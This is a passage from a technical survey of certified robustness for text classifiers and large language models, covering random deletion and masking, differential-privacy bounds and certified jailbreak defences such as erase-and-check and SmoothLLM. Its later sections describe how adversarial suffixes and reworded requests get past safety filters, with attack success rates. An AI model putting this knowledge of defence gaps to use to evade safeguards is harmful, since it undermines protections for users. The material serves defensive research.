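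CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate, so each text takes 5,000 runs of the model. LipsLev, which computes a network's Lipschitz constant for edit distance, needs only one run, and its result has no sampling error. However, smoothing works with much more accurate models. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tested CERT-ED on AG-News with RoBERTa, a transformer pre-trained on a large amount of text. The ordinary accuracy was 91.0%, and the verified accuracy was 84.7% at one token edit, 75.2% at two and 38.2% at four.

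LipsLev's best network reached 38.8% at one character edit and 13.9% at two. If tokens are words separated by spaces, as in *CERT-ED*, one character edit causes at most two word edits, as when a new space splits a word. A certificate for two word edits therefore covers one character edit, and a certificate for four covers two. Smoothing verifies 75.2% of the texts at two word edits and 38.2% at four. Much of this advantage may come from using a pre-trained model, which LipsLev can't do.

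This also avoids the problem of the tokenizer's large Lipschitz constant. CERT-ED deletes whole words before the model's tokenizer runs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how many sub-word tokens a misspelling produces.

### How much to delete

The deletion rate p limits the certified radius. Even if every copy receives the same answer, a radius of r requires p^r > 1/2. At p = 0.5, a single edit can change half of the copies, so no text has a positive certified radius. Higher rates allow larger radii but leave the classifier less text.

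*CERT-ED* measured this trade-off with RoBERTa models that had learned from texts with deletions. (The guarantee holds without such training, but *RS-Del* warns that ordinary classifiers generally do poorly on altered inputs.) The table shows the ceiling for each rate, followed by the accuracy and median certified radius on three collections. AG-News items have 38 words on average, and the IMDB film reviews and SpamAssassin emails about 230:

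| Deleted | Ceiling | AG-News | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.8%, 0 | 94.3%, 0 | 98.2%, 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 95.1%, 1 | 93.2%, 1 | 98.5%, 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 94.6%, 1 | 93.0%, 1 | 98.2%, 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 |

On SpamAssassin, the classifier is so consistent that the median radius equals the ceiling set by the deletion rate, for all rates up to 90%. On AG-News, the radius stops growing at 90%. At 99%, the program deletes every word of a 38-word item in about 68% of the copies. The classifier has to give the same answer for all empty copies, and its accuracy falls to that of guessing among four topics.

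Deletion starts to reduce accuracy at lower rates for film reviews than for emails of the same length. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because single words such as "not" can decide the sentiment of a review. They contrast this with fake news detection, which typically relies on more global features of a text. The classifier for SatNews, a collection of satirical and real news articles, still reached 85.8% accuracy at a deletion rate of 99%, which leaves fewer than four words of an average article.

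Longer inputs tolerate even more deletion. *RS-Del* tested the method on malware detection, where the tokens are the bytes of a program file. These are the results on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs on which the detector without smoothing had an accuracy of 98.9%:

| Deleted | Ceiling | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 68 | 98.1% | 68 |
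| 99.5% | 138 | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 83.7% | 688 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the method verified 91% of the files against any 128 byte edits. To judge whether such a radius is useful, Huang and colleagues looked at YARA, a widely used tool that detects malware with fixed rules. In a sample of files, 83% of the rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most rules with edits in this range. But 137 bytes are about 0.06% of a typical file in the collection, and attackers can change far more. Four of the six published attacks tested made more edits than the certificates cover. Smoothing still gave the lowest success rate for four of the six attacks.

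The radii can differ between classes, which is useful because attackers want malware to look harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when more than 5% of the copies look malicious, rather than more than half. If all copies of a malicious file look malicious, the alarm persists while p^r > 0.05, which at p = 0.995 allows 597 edits instead of 138. In return, a harmless file whose copies all look harmless is safe from a false alarm for only 10 edits. By adjusting the threshold, *RS-Del* raised the median radius for malware to 582 bytes without losing accuracy.

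### Deletion compared with masking

*CERT-ED* compared deletion with RanMASK on five collections. Both methods used the same RoBERTa model and the same numbers of copies. The table shows accuracy and median certified radius in words, with the best of three rates (80%, 90% and 95%) for each collection:

| Collection | Average words | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
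| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

The radii look similar, but RanMASK's cover only substitutions, so the paper also counts the texts within each radius. For SatNews, the median count is about 10⁴⁷ for RanMASK and at least 10⁵⁴ for CERT-ED, and part of the difference comes from CERT-ED's larger radius.

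CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on all the collections except AG-News. Huang and colleagues explain that masking preserves the length and spacing of a text, which helps when few words remain, but that the many mask symbols in a long text may confuse the model. Deletion also makes the copies shorter, and CERT-ED was about three times as fast as RanMASK.

Huang and colleagues also ran five attacks against each model. On AG-News, TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones, reduced the accuracy of the model without smoothing to 22.1%, while RanMASK kept 48.5% and CERT-ED 56.1%. Against Clare, which also inserts words, RanMASK did better, with 77.3% compared with 67.9% for CERT-ED. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the limit of ten minutes per text. CERT-ED answers faster, so Clare could query it about 8,900 times on average, compared with 4,250 times for RanMASK.

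### Improvements since 2024

A single deletion rate has to suit both short and long texts. AdaptDel, a method by Huang and colleagues, instead raises the rate with length, so that about the same number of words remains in every long text. For example, if texts average 200 words and the basic rate is 90%, about 20 words remain. The rate for a 1,000-word text is then 98%, which raises the ceiling from 6 to roughly 34 edits.

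This makes the proof harder, because an insertion changes the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate, which changes the probability of even the copies without the new word. The size of this change depends on how many words remain in the copy. AdaptDel assumes the worst case, in which the correct answers fall on the copies whose probability drops most (or rises least), and calculates the resulting limit for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the radius. In tests on four collections, AdaptDel and a version with further tuning increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average. The median number of texts within the radius grew by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than with the earlier methods.

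*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces the number of model runs. It computes full certificates for a few hundred unlabelled texts, then sets a threshold for the model's confidence on a single random copy so that texts without a full certificate rarely pass. Certifying a new text takes one run, plus 50 to determine the prediction. Because the check uses a random copy, an attacker's edits can change the probability of passing only by a limited amount, and the threshold allows for this.

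The check takes less computation, but its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee limits how often, on average over future texts, the check approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. This limit was 5% in the experiments. The guarantee does not cover any particular text, and it can fail if the texts in use differ from those used to set the threshold. The check also approves fewer texts than the full certificate. On AG-News, the share of predictions that were both correct and approved was 66.3% at one edit and 23.5% at three, compared with 84.7% and 60.3% for CERT-ED. The check's figures cover only insertions, while CERT-ED's cover all edits.

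*RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank documents by relevance. To move a document up the ranking, an attacker has to choose words that work together, and a randomly masked copy usually contains only some of them.

### Bounds that multiply instead of add

Differential privacy suggests a different condition on the random copies. Instead of limiting the difference between two probabilities, it limits their ratio. If x and x′ are one edit apart, then for every set S of possible copies,

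the probability that φ(x) is in S ≤ e^ε · the probability that φ(x′) is in S,

and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. In a chain of d edits the factors multiply, so the probabilities change by at most a factor of e^(εd). The logarithm of each smoothed score is therefore Lipschitz with constant ε, as long as the score isn't 0.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) was the first to connect this condition with adversarial examples, by hiding the contribution of a few pixels to an image instead of one person's data. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to attacks that replace words with synonyms. It treats the sentence as a database and each word as a record, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains.

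If the predicted class has score μ, all other classes together have 1 − μ. After d edits they have at most e^(εd) · (1 − μ), so the prediction stands while

e^(εd) · (1 − μ) < 1/2.

Deletion satisfies the ratio condition in only one direction. If x′ is x without one of its tokens, then a copy of x loses that token with probability p and is then distributed like a copy of x′, so no outcome is more than 1/p times as likely for x′ as for x. But if the token occurs nowhere else in x, some copies of x contain it and no copy of x′ can, so the ratio has no finite bound in the other direction.

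Random replacement satisfies the condition in both directions. Suppose every word belongs to a group of ten synonyms, and the program replaces each word, with probability 0.9, by a random member of its group. A copy has the original word with probability 0.19 and each other member with probability 0.09. The ratio is 2.11, so ε is about 0.75. If the program instead drew from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the ratio would be more than 5,000 and the condition would be practically useless. This helps explain why random replacement is suited to defending against attacks limited to synonyms.

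The same random replacement also satisfies an additive bound. Copies of two texts with d different words can coincide whenever the program replaces all d of them, so the scores change by at most 1 − 0.9^d, as with deletion. Which bound certifies more edits depends on the score:

| Score of the predicted class | Additive bound | Multiplicative bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 8 |

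The additive bound gives a radius of at most 6, even for a score of 1, while the multiplicative radius grows without limit as the score approaches 1. In practice, the number of sampled copies limits the multiplicative radius. If all N copies receive the same answer, the upper bound on 1 − μ is about 3/N at 95% confidence, so 4,000 copies certify eight substitutions. Each further substitution multiplies the number of copies needed by 2.11, so certifying nine would take about 5,000 copies and ten about 10,500.

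## What has been certified for large language models?

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that its predicted label stays the same. A language model that writes text has no such label, and two responses can differ in every word but give the same answer. Researchers therefore add a yes-or-no judgement about the prompt or the response and certify that judgement. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for models that read both images and text. A second program, called an oracle, sorts each response into one of a few classes, such as harmful and harmless. The model and the oracle together form a classifier, so randomized smoothing applies to them.

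The guarantee then also depends on the oracle, and the theory assumes a limit on its error rate. If the oracle misjudges at most 3% of the responses, a smoothed score of 0.95 for "harmless" means that at least 92% of them really are harmless. This limit must also hold for edited prompts, but an attacker can look for prompts whose responses the oracle misjudges.

Most certificates for language models concern *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that make a model help with a request it would normally refuse. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses three properties that one could certify: that a separate detector still flags a harmful prompt, that the model doesn't begin its response with "sure", or that an oracle judges the response safe. The paper reports results only for detectors, because its bounds are too weak to certify the model's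 responses.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first certified defence against jailbreaks. It protects against tokens added to a harmful prompt. In its simplest form, the program erases up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter classifies any of them as harmful. For example, if the filter classifies a 12-token prompt as harmful, the program with d = 20 also rejects that prompt with 5 tokens appended, because one of the shortened versions is the original prompt.

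This proof needs no Lipschitz constant or random sampling. Every harmful prompt that the filter detects has a certified radius of d, which the defender chooses in advance. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. On AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests and strings, the certified accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

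A filter that labels every prompt harmful would also have a certified accuracy of 100%, so accuracy on harmless prompts matters too. Increasing d makes false alarms more likely, because the program rejects a harmless prompt if any shortened version is labelled harmful. At d = 20, the program still labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

Other versions allow additions anywhere in the prompt but need many more runs of the filter. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, checking for a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs. Checking for one block of up to 20 tokens at any position takes 1,811 runs, and checking for up to five scattered tokens takes about 79 million.

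The certificate covers only insertions. If someone also replaces a word of the original request, erasing the additions leaves a different request, which the filter may not flag. The tokenizer can cause a similar problem, because letters appended to the last word may merge with it into a new token. Erasing that token removes part of the original request.

### Guarantees that depend on how fragile an attack is

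SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and passes the copies to the language model. If more than half of the responses are harmful, it returns a harmful one. Otherwise, it returns a harmless one.

The guarantee is for prompts that consist of a harmful request and a suffix that makes the model comply. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k-unstable* if it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Let α be the probability that a random copy leads to a harmless response. The defence then succeeds with probability

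C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

For example, suppose a prompt has 100 characters, the last 20 are the suffix, and the program replaces 10 random characters in each copy. If the suffix is 2-unstable, α is the probability that at least two of the replaced characters are in the suffix, which is 64%. (This ignores the small chance that a replacement matches the original character.) With ten copies, the defence has an 89% chance of success. If the suffix is 3-unstable, α is only 32% and the vote reduces the chance of success to 18%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same voting formula for changes to a block of consecutive characters, with a different α.

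This guarantee is conditional because k depends on the suffix and the model, and the defender knows neither the suffix nor k. Confirming a value of k would require running the model on every possible change to the suffix. An attacker can also look for suffixes that tolerate more changes. By contrast, the bounds for random masking and deletion hold for any classifier and for every text within a given number of edits.

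Robey and colleagues describe their assumption as a simplification. They support it with tests in which changing 10% of a suffix's characters reduced an attack's success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change. This rate is an average over many suffixes, so it doesn't show that any particular suffix is k-unstable. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the assumption rarely holds in practice, because success rates decline exponentially as more characters change rather than dropping to zero at some k. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters have changed. This weaker assumption fits the data better, but the data come from known attacks, so the guarantee remains conditional.

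Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Their program changes random characters or words in each copy of the request, then rewrites it as normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. It passes the repaired copies to the model and refuses the request if at least half of the responses are refusals.

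They prove that the defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(log(1/ε)/(2N)).

With ten copies and a target of 95%, the theorem's bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The paper calls this bound tight, but an exact binomial calculation shows that 0.70 is enough. The theorem only describes how voting amplifies α. It gives no radius, because it doesn't limit how far an edit to the prompt can reduce α.

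The paper also introduces what it calls a Lipschitz constant L, through the inequality α(q) ≥ α(0) + L·q, where q is the share of the prompt that the defender changes. A Lipschitz condition would limit how fast α can change, whereas this inequality requires α to rise at some minimum rate. A larger L is therefore better, and L is unrelated to the model's sensitivity to an attacker's edits.

In tests on AdvBench, the repair step made the defence more useful. On Vicuna-7B, the defence with this step reduced the success rate of an attack that appends suffixes from 95.2% to 0%, while SmoothLLM reduced it to 8.6%. The model's accuracy on harmless instructions was 38.1% without a defence, 36.7% with this one and 19.8% with SmoothLLM. When Lin and colleagues adapted another attack to each defence, it succeeded against their own on 22% of requests for Vicuna-7B, 2% for Llama-2-7B, 12% for Qwen2.5-7B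 and 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Certifying a detector with a knapsack bound

Chen and colleagues derive radii that need no assumption about how fragile an attack is. They smooth a safety detector, a language model instructed to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". To make each noisy copy of the input, they either mask each token with probability β or replace it with a random token with the same probability. A second model then reconstructs a plausible text from each copy, and the detector judges the result. The proof treats the second model and the detector as a single classifier, so the reconstruction doesn't affect it.

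Let p_A be the share of noisy copies of a harmful prompt that the detector calls unsafe. To find the lowest share possible after d substitutions, Chen and colleagues solve a *knapsack problem*, in which one chooses items with given weights and values. Each possible noisy copy is an item, with its probability under the original prompt as its weight and its probability under the edited prompt as its value. The chosen items are the copies that a worst-case detector calls unsafe, and they must have a total weight of p_A and the smallest possible total value. One finds them by taking the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, including a fraction of the last one if necessary.

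With masking, any copy that shows at least one of the d original tokens has value 0, because the edited prompt can't produce it. These copies have a total weight of 1 − β^d. The worst-case detector uses them first, so the share after the edits is at least

p_A − (1 − β^d).

Shared random choices give the same bound for masking. The knapsack method helps more with random replacement, where the copies have several different ratios. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p_A and β, replacement never has a smaller radius than masking, provided β isn't extremely close to 1. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the two radii differed in only one of 12 comparisons, where replacement certified two substitutions and masking certified one.

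These bounds are weak at the usual threshold of one half. With β = 0.1, a prompt with p_A = 1 is only guaranteed a share of 0.1 after one substitution and 0.01 after two. Chen and colleagues therefore let the detector raise an alarm if at least 0.0046% of the copies look unsafe. If p_A is 0.999, the share after two substitutions is at least 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009, which is well above this threshold. After three, the bound is 0, so the certified radius is 2. The following table shows how the mean radius for masking depends on the threshold, for three of the detectors:

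| Share of unsafe copies that triggers an alarm | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 |
| 0.01% | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 1.15 |
| 1% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 |

Such a low threshold could cause many false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose it by testing 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a set of harmless prompts. If none of a prompt's copies looks unsafe, one can be 99% confident that the true share of its noisy copies that look unsafe is at most 0.0046%. Because they used the same prompts to set the threshold, the test doesn't independently estimate the false alarm rate.

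The low threshold is also why the method doesn't extend to the responses. A detector can reasonably raise an alarm when very few copies look unsafe. But if one applied the same threshold to an oracle that judges responses, the certificate would guarantee only that 0.0046% of the responses are safe.

The next table shows the average certified radius for 50 AdvBench requests with β = 0.1. The last row is for a version that replaces random characters, as SmoothLLM does, so its radii count characters:

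| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Replaced tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Replaced characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens in each request whose removal would make the request harmless. These sets averaged 3.12 tokens, so a detector that always agrees with their judgement can have an average radius of at most 2.12. GPT-4o comes close to this limit.

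The certificates require a lot of computation. Each one uses a million noisy copies of a prompt and holds for that prompt with 99% confidence. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. Using 10,000 copies per prompt reduces the mean radius for masking only from 1.64 to 1.39. Seferis and colleagues likewise find that the number of samples can be cut by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little loss.

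To study suffixes, Chen and colleagues appended 20 copies of a padding string to each prompt and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the first 10 tokens. The average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.57 with masking and 6.41 with replacement. These radii count substitutions in the noisy part of the prompt, so they don't cover suffixes of arbitrary length.

None of these certificates covers insertions or deletions in general. Chen and colleagues suggest that covering them may require noise that randomly inserts and deletes tokens. Random deletion alone would be enough, because its bound has the same form, p_A − (1 − β^d), and holds for edit distance. The bound does not determine whether the detectors would recognise harmful requests as reliably with tokens missing.

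### How the number of visible tokens limits the radius

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies whether a model refuses or complies. Its method, certified semantic smoothing, keeps the system's instructions and formatting fixed and prevents the model from attending to a random selection of the user's tokens. Because language models often misunderstand prompts with missing tokens, Cheng and colleagues also train Llama-3-8B on such prompts, a step they call noise-augmented alignment tuning.

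As with random masking, the bound depends on the probability that none of r replaced tokens is among the k visible ones out of n. It comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

ρ = C(n − r, k)/C(n, k).

No answer's share can change by more than 1 − ρ. If the two leading answers have shares p_A and p_B, the prediction therefore stands as long as

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

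Take a prompt of 100 tokens, with p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05. The difference is 0.9, so ρ has to be above 0.55. If 10 tokens stay visible, ρ is 0.58 for five replacements and 0.52 for six, so the certified radius is 5. The radius shrinks quickly as more tokens stay visible:

| Visible tokens out of 100 | ρ for one replacement | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 2 |
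| 30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The table keeps p_A fixed to isolate the effect of k. In practice, p_A usually falls when the model sees fewer tokens.

Cheng and colleagues report much larger radii, which their proof does not support. The proof gives the condition above, but the theorem and the algorithm use p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, which is easier to satisfy because the right-hand side is smaller by 1. A simple example shows that this condition is wrong. Suppose a model complies with a request only if it sees one particular word, and otherwise refuses. If 70 of 100 tokens stay visible, an attacker who replaces one token with this word changes the answer for 70% of the copies, and so changes the majority answer. For one replacement, the theorem's condition requires a difference above 1 − 2 · 0.3 = 0.4. The difference before the attack is 1, so the algorithm would certify a prediction that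 a single edit can reverse.

The next table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius that the proof allows, even if every copy receives the same answer. The last column shows the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Visible share | Reported radius | Largest radius by the proof | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
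| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

The paper recommends keeping 70% of the tokens, but the proof certifies nothing at that setting. The paper reports a radius of 8, but even the printed condition allows at most 7 edits with the 100,000 copies that Cheng and colleagues used. The proof covers only substitutions, although the paper mentions insertions and deletions when it describes the attacker.

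The defence may still work well against known attacks despite these problems with its certificates. With 70% of the tokens visible, it reduced the success rate of an attack on Llama-3-8B from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is a test result, so a stronger attack may do better.

### Synonyms and distances between token vectors

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify answers to ordinary tasks as well as testing defences against attacks. Their program first asks a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the most important ones. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, with random words replaced by similar ones. It groups the copies by meaning, discards all but the largest group, and takes a majority vote among the answers for the remaining copies. The table shows the average certified number of word substitutions for ChatGPT-3.5, with RanMASK applied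 to the same shortened texts for comparison:

| Task | RanMASK | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| AG-News (news topics) | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.80 | 1.16 |

The certificate multiplies the hypergeometric bound 1 − ρ by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that represents how reliably the replacements preserve meaning. Using any γ below 1 requires evidence about the particular model, because a classifier whose output depends on a single word can reach the full bound.

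The random replacements raise a more basic problem. The bound for masking relies on the copies not depending on the hidden words, so that two texts that differ in one word often produce identical copies. CluCERT formally defines the replacement as a function of the masked text, but the program draws its candidates mainly from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. If the program looks up synonyms of the hidden word, the copies still depend on that word. For example, if an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "awful", the copies of the edited text contain "awful" or something similar, so they may never match a copy of the original.

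Discarding copies can also enlarge the effect of an edit. If half of the copies remain, a change in 10% of all copies can affect 20% of the votes. The radius applies to the shortened text and doesn't automatically carry over to the original, where a single edit may change which words the language model rates as important. The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates than as proven guarantees.

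A certificate can also distinguish similar words from unrelated ones by measuring how far a token's vector moves. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their vectors. Its certificate accounts for both the number of changed tokens and how far their vectors move. Replacing "happy" with "glad" can then use up less of the permitted change than replacing it with an unrelated word.

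The standard bound for Gaussian noise shows why the distance matters. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an edit moves the concatenated token vectors by a Euclidean distance D, a smoothed score p_A is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1 and p_A = 0.95, replacing a token with one at distance 0.3 leaves a score of at least 0.91. If the new token is at distance 1.4, the bound is only 0.60. Four replacements at distance 0.3 move the concatenated vectors by 0.3 · √4 = 0.6, which still leaves at least 0.85. A method that counts only changed tokens would treat these four replacements as worse than the single distant one.

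The paper handles suffixes by padding every prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens. An attacker appends a suffix by replacing some of these dummy tokens, so the length stays the same. The guarantee covers any suffix that fits within this fixed length.

### Certified radii, prompt lengths and tests

The radii for unrestricted token substitutions are small compared with the prompts that people use. Two tokens can be a substantial part of a one-sentence request but only 0.2% of a 1,000-token prompt, and the coding agents that Zhang and Cao observed used up to about a million tokens. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses certificates for conversations, which also include earlier messages.

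Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by repeating each AdvBench request several times. With Llama-3-8B and masking, the average radius rose at first and then levelled off:

| Repetitions | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 |

The masking rate β and the alarm threshold set a ceiling on the radius that doesn't depend on the prompt. Even if every copy looks unsafe, the bound after d substitutions is β^d. With β = 0.1, the bound is 0.01% for d = 4 but 0.001% for d = 5, which is below the threshold of 0.0046%, so the radius can't exceed 4. With β = 0.25, it can't exceed 7. After five repetitions, the average radii are close to these ceilings. More masking raises the ceiling but hides more of the request. For requests without repetition, the average radius falls to 0.94 at β = 0.5.

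Tests give upper bounds on robustness, but these bounds are often too high because the attacks miss prompts that would work. Chen and colleagues attacked several defences with suffixes of 20 tokens, using full access to the model and the defence. With nearly all the deterministic defences they tested, the models refused 0% of the requests. The models still refused 80% to 88% with random masking or replacement, and 62% to 68% with SmoothLLM. Chen and colleagues consider the figures for the randomised defences far too optimistic, because the noise makes it hard for an attack to find prompts that work.

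Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the certificates for masking directly with the test results, because the certificates are for a detector's alarm, while the tests use a list of typical phrases to count refusals in a different system's responses. The two results therefore don't show that the true robustness of masking at 20 tokens lies between the certified 0%, which reflects that the certificates end at about seven tokens, and the 88% from the tests.

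In experiments by Lin and colleagues, erase-and-check blocked every suffix attack on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, but attacks that reworded the whole request succeeded in up to 37% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 40% on GPT-3.5-turbo. These results are consistent with the certificate, which covers only additions to a request that the filter already flags.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Academic researchers obtained the radii for GPT-4o and ChatGPT-3.5 by adding their own smoothing to the models, so the radii don't apply to the products as OpenAI runs them.

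## Which tasks need a model that changes its answer after one edit?

"The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by one word, but the first is a positive review and the second is a negative one. A model that classifies both correctly must change its answer after a single insertion, so its certified radius is 0 for both sentences. No training method or sharper proof can raise this radius, because the task requires the answer to change.

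### How far apart the classes have to be

Suppose a model correctly gives two texts x and y different labels, and its prediction stays the same within r edits of each. Then x and y are at least 2r + 1 edits apart under a path metric such as edit distance. If they were 2r or fewer edits apart, a shortest path between them would pass through a text z within r edits of both. The model would have to give z both labels, which is impossible. If the two radii differ, the same argument shows that their sum is at most d(x, y) − 1. Two reviews three edits apart can both have radius 1, or one can have radius 2 and the other 0.

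The converse also holds. Let A and B be the sets of texts with each label, let s be the smallest number of edits between them, and let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest text in A. Define

f(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A))/2.

By the triangle inequality, one edit changes each of the two distances by at most 1, so f is Lipschitz with constant 1. On A, f is at least s/2, and on B it is at most −s/2. A classifier that predicts A when f is positive and B when it is negative is therefore right on every text in both sets, and fewer than s/2 edits cannot change its answer on any of them. When s = 2r + 1, the radius is r, the largest that the separation bound allows.

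If every text had a correct label, s would be 1, because any path of single edits from A to B has to cross from one set to the other. A positive radius at every labelled text therefore requires a buffer of texts whose label doesn't matter, such as garbled or neutral ones.

### Learning from examples

The function f uses every text in A and B, but a learner has only a sample. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, look for a function that is at least 1 on the positive training examples and at most −1 on the negative ones, with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant L. Every training example is then at least 1/L away from any point where the function is 0. Their framework works in any bounded metric space, and edit distance on strings is one of their examples. If nothing else restricts the function, one solution is the nearest-neighbour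 classifier, which gives each text the label of the closest training text.

This classifier has a certified radius under edit distance and uses no neural network. If the nearest positive review is 150 edits away and the nearest negative one is 160, f equals 5, so the radius is 4. But edit distance mostly reflects which words two reviews share, so the predictions would probably often be wrong.

Two training examples with different labels at distance d force L to be at least 2/d. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that two very close examples therefore make the constant very large for real-valued inputs. On text, L never has to exceed 2, because different texts are at least one edit apart. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) reduces L by allowing some training errors. Suppose one positive and one negative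 review are a single edit apart, while all other pairs with different labels are at least 20 edits apart. Fitting every review requires L = 2. If the learner may misclassify one review of the close pair, L = 0.1 is enough, and the remaining reviews have a radius of 9 edits.

Gottlieb and colleagues also bound the number of examples needed. Let D be the largest distance in the space, and let q be the space's *doubling dimension*, meaning that 2^q balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Once the sample size n exceeds about (L · D)^q, the error of a Lipschitz classifier that fits the sample falls almost in proportion to 1/n. With L = 0.1 and D = 200, that threshold is about 8,000 examples if q is 3, but about 10¹³ if q is 10. For the set of all binary strings under Hamming distance, q grows in proportion to string length. Real texts are a small part of all possible strings, so their dimension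 may be much lower.

### Separated examples and separated classes

For images, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest distance between training examples of different classes. The distance is the largest change in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
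| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (objects) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the attack size, so a function like f classifies these images correctly and robustly. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data. They attribute the lower accuracy of robust networks to training methods, which produce large gaps between training and test accuracy.

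The same measurement would be misleading for text. Two 200-word film reviews by different people are probably more than a hundred edits apart, so a collection of reviews would look very well separated. Yet adding a single "not" can reverse a review's verdict, and the measurement would rarely reflect this because the collection hardly ever contains both versions.

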